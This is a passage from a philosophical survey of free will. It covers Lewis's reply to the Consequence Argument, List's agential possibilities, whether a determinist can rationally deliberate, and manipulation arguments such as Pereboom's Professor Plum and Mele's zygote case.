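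Pruss (2010), in the blog post *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. Lewis seems right to deny it as it stands, since I can raise my hand, and the sun would still rise tomorrow if I did, but I can't make the sun rise. Incompatibilists might instead use a narrower principle, limited to cases where B would not otherwise have been the case, which is harder to dismiss.

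Beebee objects that no single view of the laws of nature supports both halves of Lewis's position. On a view that descends from Hume, laws only summarise what happens and don't constrain it, so they prevent Mara neither from handing the wallet in nor from throwing it faster than light. On the rival view, laws do constrain what happens. They then rule out the faster-than-light throw, but also the extra firing of neurons that Mara would have needed before she could hand the wallet in. Either way, Lewis has given us no reason to think that she has one ability and lacks the other.

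This doesn't support van Inwagen's claim that Lewis is committed to something absurd, because Lewis never has to say that Mara could change the laws. But incompatibilists can still hold that we are able to do only what we can do without the past or the laws having been different. To many people that sounds like common sense, and Lewis's distinction gives them no reason to stop believing it.

### The past would have been different

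Other compatibilists, including John Perry and Cian Dorr, hold that if Mara had handed the wallet in, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been at least slightly different, all the way back to the Big Bang. This means only that she has an ability she was never going to use in the actual circumstances, not that she has the power to alter the past. Drescher reasoned in a similar way about his raised hand, though he went further and claimed to have a choice about the past itself.

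To show that such claims are harmless, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says he would have to be much richer to be dancing on the Riviera right now. He means that he would have needed more money beforehand, not that going there to dance would make him rich.

The example does show that an action can require a different past without causing one. But it also suits the incompatibilist, because a man who can't afford the fare is *not able* to dance on the Riviera tonight, and the reason is that he lacks the past he would have needed. Mara would also have needed a different past to return the wallet, so the incompatibilist can ask why she was any more able to return it. A compatibilist has to say that the lack of money is an obstacle in a way that the lack of a different past isn't, and that requires an account of ability.

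### Abilities as dispositions

Beebee later reached a similar conclusion about Lewis. In the abstract of a talk, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* (2018), she defends him against the charge that his free agents would have to perform miracles, but says he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to rule out their being able to. Mara would hand in the wallet if she tried, but she wouldn't throw anything faster than light however hard she tried. The difficulty is to keep this advantage without making Danielle a counterexample again.

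Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have each proposed a way to do it, by treating the ability to do otherwise as a disposition or a set of dispositions. A sugar cube is soluble because of its structure, even if it never gets wet. To test for solubility, we keep that structure the same and imagine the cube in water. Likewise, to find out whether Mara could have handed the wallet in, we keep whatever underlies her decisions the same and imagine a range of circumstances in which it works without interference. In some she hears that the fine is larger, and in others somebody mentions that the money might be the owner's rent. If she hands the wallet in often enough, she had the ability, though she didn't use it. When we do the same with Danielle, she never picks up the blond dog, because whatever underlies her decisions can't produce that choice.

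This test doesn't require us to keep the entire past and the laws of nature the same. We don't do so when we judge whether dry sugar is soluble, and nobody concludes that determinism makes it insoluble.

Critics doubt that compatibilists can test what an agent was able to do by imagining all interference removed. In Frankfurt's example, Black stands ready to make Jones shoot if Jones wavers. Vihvelin, Smith and Fara would say that Jones was nevertheless able not to shoot, since without Black he might well have refrained. Fischer thinks this describes the control Jones exercised in shooting but doesn't show he was free to do anything else. The same worry arises with a pianist locked in a room without a piano, who keeps her skill but can't play there. Mara may likewise have the general capacity to return wallets and still have lacked what she needed to return this one.

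Lewis's outline seems to me to give a better answer, because it explains which causes take an ability away. He proposes that someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would prevent her, and would still be there if things were slightly different. Shackles, paralysis, lack of money and phobias are obstacles. The many small details of the past that led to her choice are not obstacles, even if they guaranteed it, because a slight change in them might have led to a different choice.

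This gives the distinction that the conditional analysis leaves out. Danielle's aversion would survive almost any small change in her circumstances, but a slightly higher risk of the fine would have changed Mara's mind, so Mara's preference was not much of an obstacle.

The drawback appears with people who have stronger preferences. Lewis accepts that an overwhelming balance of reasons can be an obstacle, and he understands "I can't, I'd go to jail" and Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other" this way. Then a man so greedy that no realistic fine would move him was less able to return the wallet than Mara, and so, it seems, less to blame. *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, a commentary on the outline, suggests a different restriction: a choice is available to someone if, roughly, she could be reasoned into it. This excludes choices blocked by a phobia, but returning the wallet may still be available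 to some very greedy people. But "could be reasoned into it" contains another "could", and incompatibilists will ask whether it means more than that she would have chosen differently after a different conversation.

In the outline, Lewis also gives a "simple proof of compatibilism". He takes it as a fact, more certain than any philosophical theory, that we often have a choice about what to do. Nobody knows whether determinism is true. So, for all we know, determinism is true and we have choices, and he concludes that the two are compatible. But something can be possible for all we know and still be impossible, as a false mathematical conjecture is before anyone refutes it. Lewis anticipates this objection and calls such precedents irrelevant, but he doesn't explain why in his notes.

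### Forks at the level of the mind

Christian List accepts more of the incompatibilist's picture than any of these philosophers. In *Agential possibilities* (2023) he agrees that agency requires more than one course of action to be really possible, and thinks compatibilists who drop this requirement weaken the idea of agency. But he argues that an agent can have several possible courses of action at the psychological level even if only one future is possible at the physical level.

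Many different arrangements of particles in Mara's brain would amount to her seeing the wallet, since her psychological state doesn't depend on the position of every ion. As a simple model, suppose that just three physical states, A1, B1 and C1, amount to her seeing the wallet, and that the laws of physics lead from each to exactly one next state.

| Physical history | 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
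| A | A1: sees the wallet | A2: thinks of the money | A3: keeps it |
| B | B1: sees the wallet | B2: thinks of the money | B3: returns it |
| C | C1: sees the wallet | C2: thinks of the owner | C3: returns it |

The physics is completely deterministic, so anyone who knows that the world is in state A1 can infer that Mara will keep the wallet. If we remove the state labels, such as A1, only the psychological descriptions remain. Seeing the wallet can then lead to thinking of the money or the owner, and thinking of the money can lead to keeping the wallet or returning it. Three psychological histories are possible from the same psychological state, and all three are consistent with the laws of physics.

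List concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without saying at which level of description. Physical possibility differs from *agential* possibility, which concerns what agents can do. Mara could have returned the wallet because doing so was compatible with her psychological state and its history. The account also has a sensible implication for Danielle. If no physical state that amounts to her having her condition leads to her picking up the blond dog, then picking it up was never possible for her.

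List argues that the psychological level has authority on this question because we can't explain human behaviour without it. When we explain why somebody voted for one party *rather than* another, the explanation makes sense only if she had both options. In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), he adds that the theory of rational choice distinguishes between what a person can do and what it would be rational for her to do. If only one action is ever possible, advice about which to choose is either pointless or tells people to do the impossible.

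McCarthy's formulas are a difficulty for this step. They explain greedy John's choice by comparing two options, yet John's world is deterministic and only his theory of it branches. Such an explanation requires the agent to represent several options, but it's not obvious that more than one of them must be open.

A more direct objection is that Mara had no power over what she did. Suppose the physical state at 9:00 was A1. She had no power over that, since she couldn't have told A1 from B1, and the state of the world long before there were people had already determined which it would be. She also had no power over the physical laws that lead from A1 to A3 or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, over the bridge laws that connect physical states with psychological ones and make A3 a case of keeping the wallet. By Beta, she had no power over whether she kept it. The Consequence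 Argument still works, with the bridge laws added to its premises.

List can reply that what Mara has the power to do is a question at the level of agents, where A1 and B1 do not differ. But a tossed coin also has two possible futures if we describe it only as "spinning in the air", even in a deterministic world, and we don't think the coin has any power over how it lands. Coarser descriptions produce forks wherever we use them, so to show that Mara has an ability, List must show that she has some control over which branch she takes.

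The fork between A and B suggests that she doesn't. In both histories she sees the wallet and thinks of the money, and her mind is the same in every respect until she acts. She steals in one and not in the other because of physical details that have nothing to do with her reasons, which looks like luck. We could add to the psychological description a further thought that occurs to her in B but not in A. This would explain why she returned the wallet, but the histories would then fork earlier, when the thought either came to her or didn't, and she had no more control over that. List himself objects to libertarians that random events in the brain would make our choices a matter of chance. The events in his own account aren't random, but from Mara's point of view her choice is just as much a matter of chance.

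## Whether someone who believes in determinism can rationally deliberate

Suppose Mara believes in determinism when she finds the wallet, and the Consequence Argument has convinced her that people are never able to do anything except what they actually do. She still has to decide what to do with the wallet. Several philosophers, including Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen, think she can't do so without contradicting herself. If she weighs keeping the wallet against returning it, she treats both as open to her while believing that only one is.

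This charge doesn't imply that determinism is false. Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) quotes Hector-Neri Castañeda, who thought that practical reasoning presupposes a choice among open courses of action. He allowed that this presupposition might be an illusion, but said that "the universe is ugly" if so, because we have to presuppose a falsehood whenever we decide anything. The charge also threatens Yudkowsky's claim that a planner makes no mistake when it marks several actions as reachable. If taking an option seriously means believing that it is open in the incompatibilist's sense, every chooser in a deterministic world is mistaken every time.

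The trouble comes from Mara's second belief. A determinist who agrees with Lewis that she could have done otherwise can deliberate without inconsistency. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, therefore argues that philosophers should ask about people who think they lack alternatives, whether or not they are determinists. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues that the universe is not deterministic and that the debate's focus on determinism is partly a historical accident. Even if that is right, someone who denies for some other reason that she has alternatives still faces the charge of inconsistency.

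### A room with two doors

Van Inwagen holds that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that she can do it. In his example, you are in a room with two doors and believe that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but you have no idea which is which. It seems impossible to deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin, who thinks that determinists can deliberate rationally, agrees about this case but points out that you could still deliberate about which handle to jiggle.

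According to van Inwagen, you can't deliberate because you don't believe of each door that you can leave by it. But then Mara is always in the same position. Whenever she faces several options, she believes that only one is open and doesn't know which.

The example of the doors blocks the easiest reply, which appeals to the determinist's ignorance. Kapitan points out that a determinist can believe that whatever she does is already determined without believing this of returning the wallet in particular. She lacks a belief about which action is determined, which isn't the same as believing the opposite. But you are just as ignorant about the doors, and your ignorance doesn't enable you to deliberate. The determinist has to find some other difference between Mara and you.

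### What a deliberator has to believe

Kapitan finds it in the connection between choosing and acting. On his analysis, an agent presumes that an action is open to her if and only if:

1. she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to; and
2. she presumes that, if S is any set of her beliefs, neither her doing it nor her not doing it follows from S.

In the room, you fail the first condition. The left door may be locked, so you don't believe that you would leave by it if you chose to. Mara does believe that she would return the wallet if she chose to and keep it if she chose to, and determinism gives her no reason to doubt either belief.

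The second condition is needed because the first isn't enough. Kapitan's Nadia, in an ice cream shop, knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But it gives her a rash, she may not even like it, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it. The condition concerns what the agent *presumes* about her beliefs because people forget things. Mr Hawkins decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2.44 he has forgotten, and he wonders whether to play golf at three. He still has a belief that rules out golf, but he has overlooked it, so golf seems open to him.

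On Nelkin's account, as Cohen sets it out in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, rational deliberators must believe that they have several alternatives and that their deliberation would explain their taking one rather than another. In the room, your deliberation might explain why you tried the left handle first. But if you then left by the left door, the lock on the other door would explain why you didn't leave by that one. Mara can believe that weighing the money against the stranger's relief will explain which she does. But if "alternatives" means things she is *able* to do, she can't believe that she has several, so Cohen takes the word to mean things that she might do, for all she believes.

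Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Pereboom's two conditions for rational deliberation. The first, epistemic openness, requires that for each action an agent is considering, she is not certain that she will do it or certain that she won't. Her doing it must also be consistent with everything she treats as settled, or at least she must not believe otherwise. Mara treats determinism as settled, but determinism alone doesn't rule out her returning the wallet. To rule that out, she would also need a very detailed description of the past and the laws, which she doesn't have.

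You meet this condition in the room, so Pereboom adds a second, about the efficacy of deliberation. The agent must believe of each action that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation. Mara can believe this about both things she might do with the wallet, but you can't believe it about both doors.

| | Each option open, for all she believes | Believes that acting would follow her choice | Can deliberate |
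|---|---|---|---|
| You, about which door to leave by | yes | no | no |
| Nadia, about chocolate | no | yes | no |
| Mara, about the wallet | yes | yes | yes |

So van Inwagen's example doesn't establish his principle, because there is another explanation of why you can't deliberate in the room, and that explanation doesn't apply to Mara.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen tries to show that someone could meet all these conditions and still be unable to deliberate rationally. In the example, Betty can press a left button, which gets her $1,000, or a right button, which sends the money to Oxfam. She has debts, but thinks the money would do more good at Oxfam. She also believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and that they will make her press it by briefly strengthening or weakening her selfishness while she deliberates. She doesn't know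 how the coin landed.

Betty doesn't know which button she will press, and she believes that she would press whichever she decided on. Pereboom limits his second condition to normal circumstances because he wants to allow for people who know that they sometimes act against their better judgment. Betty doesn't think her present circumstances are normal, so she can believe what the condition requires. Yet Cohen thinks it makes no sense for her to deliberate.

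He defends this verdict with a principle. Suppose you believe that someone else will do one of two things, that one guarantees a certain event and the other guarantees that it won't happen, and that you can't influence which they do. Then you can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. For example, Alex, who is watching billiards on television, can't rationally deliberate about whether to let a ball go into a pocket. Betty has no more influence over the neuroscientists than Alex has over the player.

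Cohen then varies the story, following Pereboom's four cases against compatibilism. Betty believes first that neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life, then that her community's training determined how she reasons, and finally only that determinism is true. None of these changes seems to make it easier for her to deliberate, so Cohen concludes that an ordinary determinist can't deliberate rationally either. He assumes that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and that a rational deliberator has no false belief about this. He admits that his conclusion would otherwise be extremely difficult to defend.

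Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in all four cases. Alex is only a spectator because the causes of the shot never pass through him, whereas whatever makes Betty press a button works through her own decision. Cohen had anticipated that someone might exempt the agent's own decisions from his principle, and called this exemption ad hoc. Caruso disagrees, and he seems right, since the purpose of deliberating is to make a decision.

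Still, Caruso concedes too much to the example. In Cohen's own chart, if the neuroscientists strengthen Betty's selfishness, she presses the left button whichever button she judges best. Her judgment makes no more difference than your preference for a door that may be locked. Cohen compares her to Brian, who thinks it would be best to help a friend move furniture but believes a passing bout of selfishness may lead him not to. Brian can plainly deliberate about whether to help. But he thinks only that his judgment *might* not prevail, while Betty thinks hers makes no difference. A better version of Pereboom's condition, which Mara meets and Betty doesn't, would require an agent to believe that judging an action best would make her more likely to do it.

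Cohen could change the story so that the neuroscientists also control Betty's judgment. Her judgment would then determine which button she pressed. But it would be much less obvious that she couldn't deliberate, and Caruso's reply would be the right one.

Caruso is a sceptic about free will, and accepts Pereboom's argument that manipulation and determinism rule out basic desert. Cohen thinks the arguments about deliberation and desert either both succeed or both fail. Caruso denies this because he thinks deliberation requires only that an action come about through the agent's decision, while desert requires that she be its ultimate source. So a sceptic can consistently deliberate about whether to return a wallet and deny that anyone deserves blame for keeping one.

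### The flavour the stars ruled out

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, concludes that Pereboom still can't explain how a case where deliberating would be irrational differs from one where a determinist is supposed to be able to deliberate. One possible reason is that Pereboom's second condition concerns what an agent would do if she judged an action best, but doesn't require her to believe that she could come to judge it best.

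Kapitan tests this with the case of Nadia, who has ruled out chocolate and has 32 ice cream flavours left. An astrologer has told her that there is one she is already determined not to choose, but not which one, and she believes it. If van Inwagen's explanation of the two doors is right, she can't deliberate and has to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds that unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour she enjoys only by thinking about it. Every flavour is available to her, because she would get whichever one she chose. Kapitan admits others may see the case differently, and suggests that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter.

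His verdict seems right. Thinking about which door to leave by is a waste of time because the locked door would frustrate a choice you had already made. But if the stars rule out pistachio, they do so by making Nadia not want it enough.

Chevarie-Cossette has another argument that people who believe they lack alternatives can't rationally deliberate. To deliberate rationally, we have to be able to reach a rational decision, and we can't rationally decide to do something that we believe we can't do. Suppose Cate, a juror at the Cannes film festival, learns that one of the two films she is considering is ineligible, but not which one. She can't rationally deliberate about which should get the prize. Mara could answer that whichever action she settles on, she never believes that she can't do it. But Cate could say the same, so Mara also needs to point out that Cate's vote might have no effect,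 while Mara's decision will have one.

The charge depends on van Inwagen's claim that we can deliberate only about what we believe we can do. Neil Levy's *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* argues that this claim is false. An everyday example from Chevarie-Cossette gives Levy some support. James decides to walk to work along Oxford Street without any settled belief that it is open. He just assumes that it is, which is reasonable because he has no reason to think otherwise. If Levy is right, Mara doesn't need to believe that she is able to return the wallet, so her theory doesn't contradict anything that her deliberation requires.

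Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argued that compatibilists must show that a determinist can deliberate without inconsistency and without great psychological strain. He held that earlier cases had failed to show this, and offered a new one intended to do so. The demand is fair, because a consistent position would be of little use to Mara if nobody could keep it in mind while making a decision.

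### Knowing that someone has predicted you

Some people feel that strain most when they imagine a perfect predictor. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tested software that uses a language model to lay out the assumptions behind different answers to an open question. Five of their 15 participants wrote philosophical essays, first after talking to ChatGPT and again after using the software. One asked whether you are genuinely choosing if all your choices could be perfectly predicted. In the first essay, the participant answered yes, as long as you believe several options are open. In the revised essay, the participant also required deliberation, and argued that someone who knows her choices are predictable deliberates in a way that is "almost performative".

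The student's essay contains a natural mistake, though one essay isn't evidence of what people in general think. Ye and colleagues describe the student's chooser as knowing the outcome, but the essay is about someone who knows only that her choices can be predicted. If Mara knew she was going to keep the wallet, she would fail Kapitan's second condition and Pereboom's first. If she knows only that somebody has correctly predicted her choice, she still has to work out what to do, and the prediction is correct partly because of how she works it out.

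The philosopher Howard Sobel studied agents who are almost sure that someone has predicted their action but don't know which action. According to *Critical Notice Sobel*, he thought such agents can often choose rationally, as in Newcomb's problem, where he favoured taking both boxes. The exception is a problem named after Samarra, the city in the old tale where a man fleeing Death finds Death waiting. There, any choice would look wrong on reflection once the agent had made it. The difficulty comes from that particular problem rather than from being predicted, since the agent in Newcomb's problem is just as sure that someone has predicted her.

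Telling Mara the prediction could change what she does because, as Rovelli points out, knowledge is a physical state. Once she learns what someone has predicted, she can do the opposite. Rovelli concludes that the future is necessarily open relative to what the deliberating agent knows. Kapitan's analysis implies that an omniscient being couldn't deliberate at all.

### Open for all she knows

If the compatibilists are right, Mara can believe in determinism, deny that she has alternatives and still deliberate without contradicting herself. Her deliberation also has a point, as it did for Drescher's agent between the fruit and the cliff. In that case, libertarians can't argue that because we can't help deliberating, we can't help believing in undetermined choices. Kapitan adds that our experience of choosing justifies us in saying that we are free as far as we can tell, but not that we are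 free relative to every past and present condition, since we aren't aware of them all.

But none of this shows that Mara was *able* to return the wallet. The Consequence Argument has no premise about what anyone believes. If the owner asked whether she could have returned it, she would answer poorly by saying that, for all she knew, she was going to. The man in Locke's locked room meets all of Kapitan's and Pereboom's conditions, since he doesn't know the door is locked and believes he would leave if he decided to. He can deliberate rationally about whether to stay, even though he can't leave.

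## Whether it matters where the deliberator's motives came from

Someone can pass every test for rational deliberation even if another person installed her motives. Consider the Mara who returns the wallet out of guilt. Suppose a neuroscientist presses a button just before she starts to think, reducing the weight of her guilt from 80 to 20. Keeping the wallet is now worth 80 to her, so she keeps it. She has weighed her options as carefully as ever. McCarthy would say that she chose, and it's hard to disagree, but most people would rather blame the neuroscientist.

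Philosophers have long used such stories against compatibilism. Richard Taylor imagined in 1963 that a physiologist gave him desires by pushing buttons, and said that this would make him a puppet. Robert Kane used *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. They pass Frankfurt's test, because they are wholeheartedly content with the desires that move them, but Kane thinks their wills are not their own. Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, sets out the form that these arguments share:

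1. If someone manipulates an agent into an action in a certain way, the agent is not responsible for it, even if she meets the compatibilist's conditions for acting freely.
2. Such an agent does not differ in any relevant respect from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world who meets the same conditions.
3. So an ordinary agent in a deterministic world is not responsible either.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent could have done otherwise, so it is also a problem for compatibilists like Fischer, who don't think responsibility requires alternatives.

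### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's version, on which Cohen modelled Betty's story, moves from manipulation to ordinary life in three steps. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage, and does so. As Caruso explains, Pereboom builds the main compatibilist conditions into every case. The decision is in character, because Plum often gives selfish reasons too much weight. His desire to kill her isn't irresistible, and he wants it to move him. He would have refrained if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weak. The events in his brain as he reasons and decides are also the same in every case, and only their causes differ.

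| Case | What makes Plum reason so selfishly | When |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Neuroscientists press a button that strengthens his selfish reasoning | Just before he considers killing White |
| Programming | Neuroscientists program him to be selfish often, though not always | At the start of his life |
| Upbringing | His community trains him to reason in the same way | Before he was able to resist |
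| Ordinary determinism | The past and the laws of nature, acting through a normal upbringing | From before his birth |

Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum doesn't deserve blame for killing White in the button case, since he would have spared him if the neuroscientists had left him alone. Programming Plum at birth only lengthens the delay between their intervention and the killing, and it would be arbitrary to say that the delay makes him guilty. A strict upbringing replaces the technology with training, which was equally beyond his control. The last case is ordinary determinism, with no one programming Plum or training him in this way. To show that this difference doesn't matter, Pereboom imagines a machine that came into existence without a designer and does to Plum what the neuroscientists did. Plum still seems blameless. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation of why Plum seems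 blameless in all four cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.

The other cases depend on the button case, which Pereboom has had to revise. In his 2001 version, the neuroscientists controlled Plum's every state from moment to moment, and several critics doubted that Plum acts at all under such control. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, concluded that the argument is untenable, not compatibilism. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom defends the revised version, in which the neuroscientists press a button once, by comparing the press to ordinary passing influences. People judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room and behave worse after bad news, but they remain agents.

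Pereboom also supposes that it takes at least 15 "egoistic strength units" to make Plum decide to kill White, and that the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a generous pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her, so he still responds to reasons. Eddy Nahmias suspected that we excuse Plum because we assume the neuroscientists would have supplied more units if necessary, whereas nobody would do that in an ordinary deterministic world. Pereboom therefore stipulates that their equipment can't deliver more than 15.

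These repairs make Plum an agent, but they also make it less obvious that he is blameless. If a man commits murder because his team lost, we don't excuse him, even if he wouldn't have done it had they won. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) raises the opposite objection to the button case, that direct manipulation leaves no intentional agency. If that is right, Pereboom could begin with the programming case instead, which preserves Plum's agency but makes his innocence less obvious.

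### The goddess and the embryo

Alfred Mele's zygote case avoids this difficulty because nobody interferes with the agent after his conception. Kearns (2011) quotes it in full in *Aborting the zygote argument*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the state of the universe and the laws of nature, she works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane and has excellent self-control. He deliberates rationally, judges it best to do the act that Diana wanted, and does it.

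Mele argues that Ernie isn't responsible, because of how his zygote came about, and that this origin doesn't differ significantly from a normal one in a deterministic universe. Exactly the same zygote could form in the normal way in a second deterministic universe, where Ernie would live the same life down to the smallest detail. He has no say in either universe about what caused the zygote, the rest of the universe at the time, or the laws of nature, so it would be strange if he were to blame in only one. Mele is undecided about compatibilism, and this argument is one reason he doesn't endorse it.

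Kearns asks what explains Ernie's supposed lack of freedom. If determinism alone explains it, only incompatibilists will accept the premise about Ernie. If it takes determinism and manipulation together, ordinary people, who aren't manipulated, may be free. If manipulation alone explains it, Ernie should also be unfree in an indeterministic universe. Kearns describes one in which Ernie might collapse at any moment but never does, and so carries out Diana's whole plan. But Mele treated Ernie like everyone else because the past and the laws of nature fixed his life in both universes, and they don't fix it in this new one.

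The objection shows that the argument can't safely include an explanation in its premise about Ernie. According to *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), Mele weakened his conclusion after criticism at a 2012 workshop. He now concludes only that determinism and free will never occur together, not that determinism takes away free will. An incompatibilist can still look for the best explanation afterwards, as Pereboom does. But that requires people to judge Ernie unfree before they have a view about determinism, and many don't.

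In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer starts instead from ordinary parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way. He argues that even if they did so with the specific aim that Ernie perform a certain act thirty years later, their aim would be irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for that act. If so, it's hard to see why Diana's aim should matter. Her plan can't fail, but in a deterministic universe a child whose parents had no plan is just as certain to do what he does. So someone who wasn't already troubled by determinism may find no new reason for concern in Diana's case.

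Todd (2018) extends the story by imagining many sets of starting conditions, which produce many Ernies with identical lives. When van Inwagen's God replayed Alice's decision, the outcome varied, which made it look like chance. The Ernies' decisions never vary, so each Ernie can seem like one more copy of a design. But being identical doesn't by itself excuse anyone. If Mara has good reasons to return the wallet, we'd expect all her duplicates to return it too, and we wouldn't think less of any of them because the others did the same.

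### Running the cases backwards

A compatibilist can respond to these arguments in two ways, which McKenna calls the soft line and the hard line. Those who take the soft line agree that the manipulated agent isn't responsible, and look for a relevant difference between him and an ordinary determined person. Those who take the hard line deny that the manipulated agent is clearly not responsible.

McKenna takes the hard line and goes through Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with a fuller description of Plum in the ordinary deterministic world. This Plum grew up as other people do, can feel remorse or pride about killing White, and resents people who wrong him. The two sides dispute whether he is responsible, so neither may assume an answer at the start. If, as Pereboom insists, nothing relevant changes between the cases, the question should be just as open when the cause is a strict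 upbringing, programming or a button. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in the button case, not that he is responsible. He thinks this is enough because the incompatibilist has to establish the premise that Plum isn't responsible.

Pereboom replies that this works only for someone who has decided that nothing could settle the question. A neutral inquirer is undecided but ready to learn, and the button case may teach her something because it exposes causes that are usually hidden. He appeals to Spinoza, who thought people believe they are free because they are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what causes those desires.

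McKenna accepts that the button and programming cases should move a neutral inquirer some way towards incompatibilism, but he thinks other cases should move her back. Ann, as a child, watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy, and she came to believe that life should never be wasted. She didn't control this influence, but she sees it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for the life she built on it. McKenna also argues that we learned to apply the concept of responsibility to people shaped by their genes and surroundings, so we should trust our judgments about Ann more than our judgments about people with radio-controlled brains.

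Ann is an easy case because crediting her harms nobody. Robert Harris, whom McKenna also mentions, is a harder one. He murdered two teenage boys after a childhood of extraordinary suffering and abuse, and people who learn about his childhood often become unsure how far to hold him responsible. Gary Watson suggested that incompatibilism plausibly explains this unease. But Wolf's view explains it too, since such a childhood may damage a person's ability to see what is right. Harris's case therefore doesn't settle the matter, and Pereboom doesn't claim that Plum's does. He acknowledges that Ann's case counts against him, and that he can't call a compatibilist irrational for having different intuitions about Plum.

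The main difficulty with the hard line is that its defenders must tell the man who has just learned about the button that he may deserve blame for what it led him to do. McKenna thinks compatibilists will have to accept this sooner or later, because if they find a condition that Plum fails to meet, an incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story so that Plum meets it. The soft line would be secure only if it were impossible to reproduce the causes of a free action artificially, and McKenna sees no convincing reason to think it is impossible.

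### What kind of history excuses

One case strongly supports the soft line. Suppose a woman has worked for years to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she kills someone. She wants to do it and has no reservations. Frankfurt held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his psychology, it makes no difference how he came to have it. On that view she may be fully responsible for the killing, which is hard to believe.

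Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses cases like hers to defend a condition about an agent's past. He holds that someone isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. Until the manipulators intervened, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed them.
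4. Nothing that survives of her old values could have led her to refrain.

This condition requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of history, while Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition requires her to have a particular kind. Mele is wary of requirements like theirs if they imply that nobody could be responsible for a first action. He imagines "minutelings", human bodies that scientists grow without consciousness and then supply with an adult's complete psychology, including false memories. A minuteling wakes with a minute to live and faces a serious moral decision. Mele doesn't know whether it would be responsible for its decision, so he won't adopt a condition that implies it couldn't be.

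His condition excuses the kind woman, but it doesn't excuse Plum or Ernie. Plum was often selfish before anybody pressed the button, and Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to corrupt. An appeal to history can explain why a sudden reversal of someone's values excuses her, but it doesn't help with an agent designed from the start. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, thinks that such design doesn't generally threaten responsibility. None of us controls how our own zygote forms, and Huoranszki argues that this lack of control undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions, which have nothing to do with determinism.

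Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible in the button case of Pereboom's series, because the process that produced his decision wasn't his own, but that he can be in the programming case, where the interference is confined to the beginning of his life. Pereboom answers that Plum owns his reasoning equally in both cases. When good news makes someone more generous, we don't say that her generosity came from a process that wasn't hers. Fischer would have to explain why the button takes away ownership and good news doesn't, and the most natural explanation is that somebody pressed the button on purpose.

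### When somebody else intended it

Experiments suggest that other people's intentions affect how much we blame an agent. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 people about industrial workers who raid a village for food and kill innocent people after their government has caused a food shortage. In one version the government caused the shortage deliberately to provoke an attack, and in the other it destroyed the food stores by accident. The workers had no reason to suspect a plan in either version, but the average rating of their blame was 4.35 when the government had planned the attack and 5.32 when it hadn't.

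A second study, with 334 people, suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame between the government and the workers. The government always planned an attack on one particular village. The workers received a little less blame for raiding that village (3.89) than for raiding a different one (4.27), while the government's blame hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01). Phillips and Shaw think that when the outcome matches the plan, people see the government as controlling the workers.

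Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments on which features of manipulation most affect such attributions. In one story, a tourist secretly drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperately want to kill, and he kills a man, Cedric, as the tourist planned. In a comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman, and he kills Cedric intentionally. Other experiments varied whether the first agent acted on purpose, foresaw the death or intended it. Attributed responsibility fell most with *bypassing*, in which the manipulator implants a desire or intention instead of changing the person's surroundings.

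Murray and Lombrozo also describe a study by Feltz, who put Pereboom's four cases to ordinary people. Their ratings of Plum's free will, responsibility and blame differed across all four cases. Manipulation by a brain tumour also excused him significantly less than manipulation by a person.

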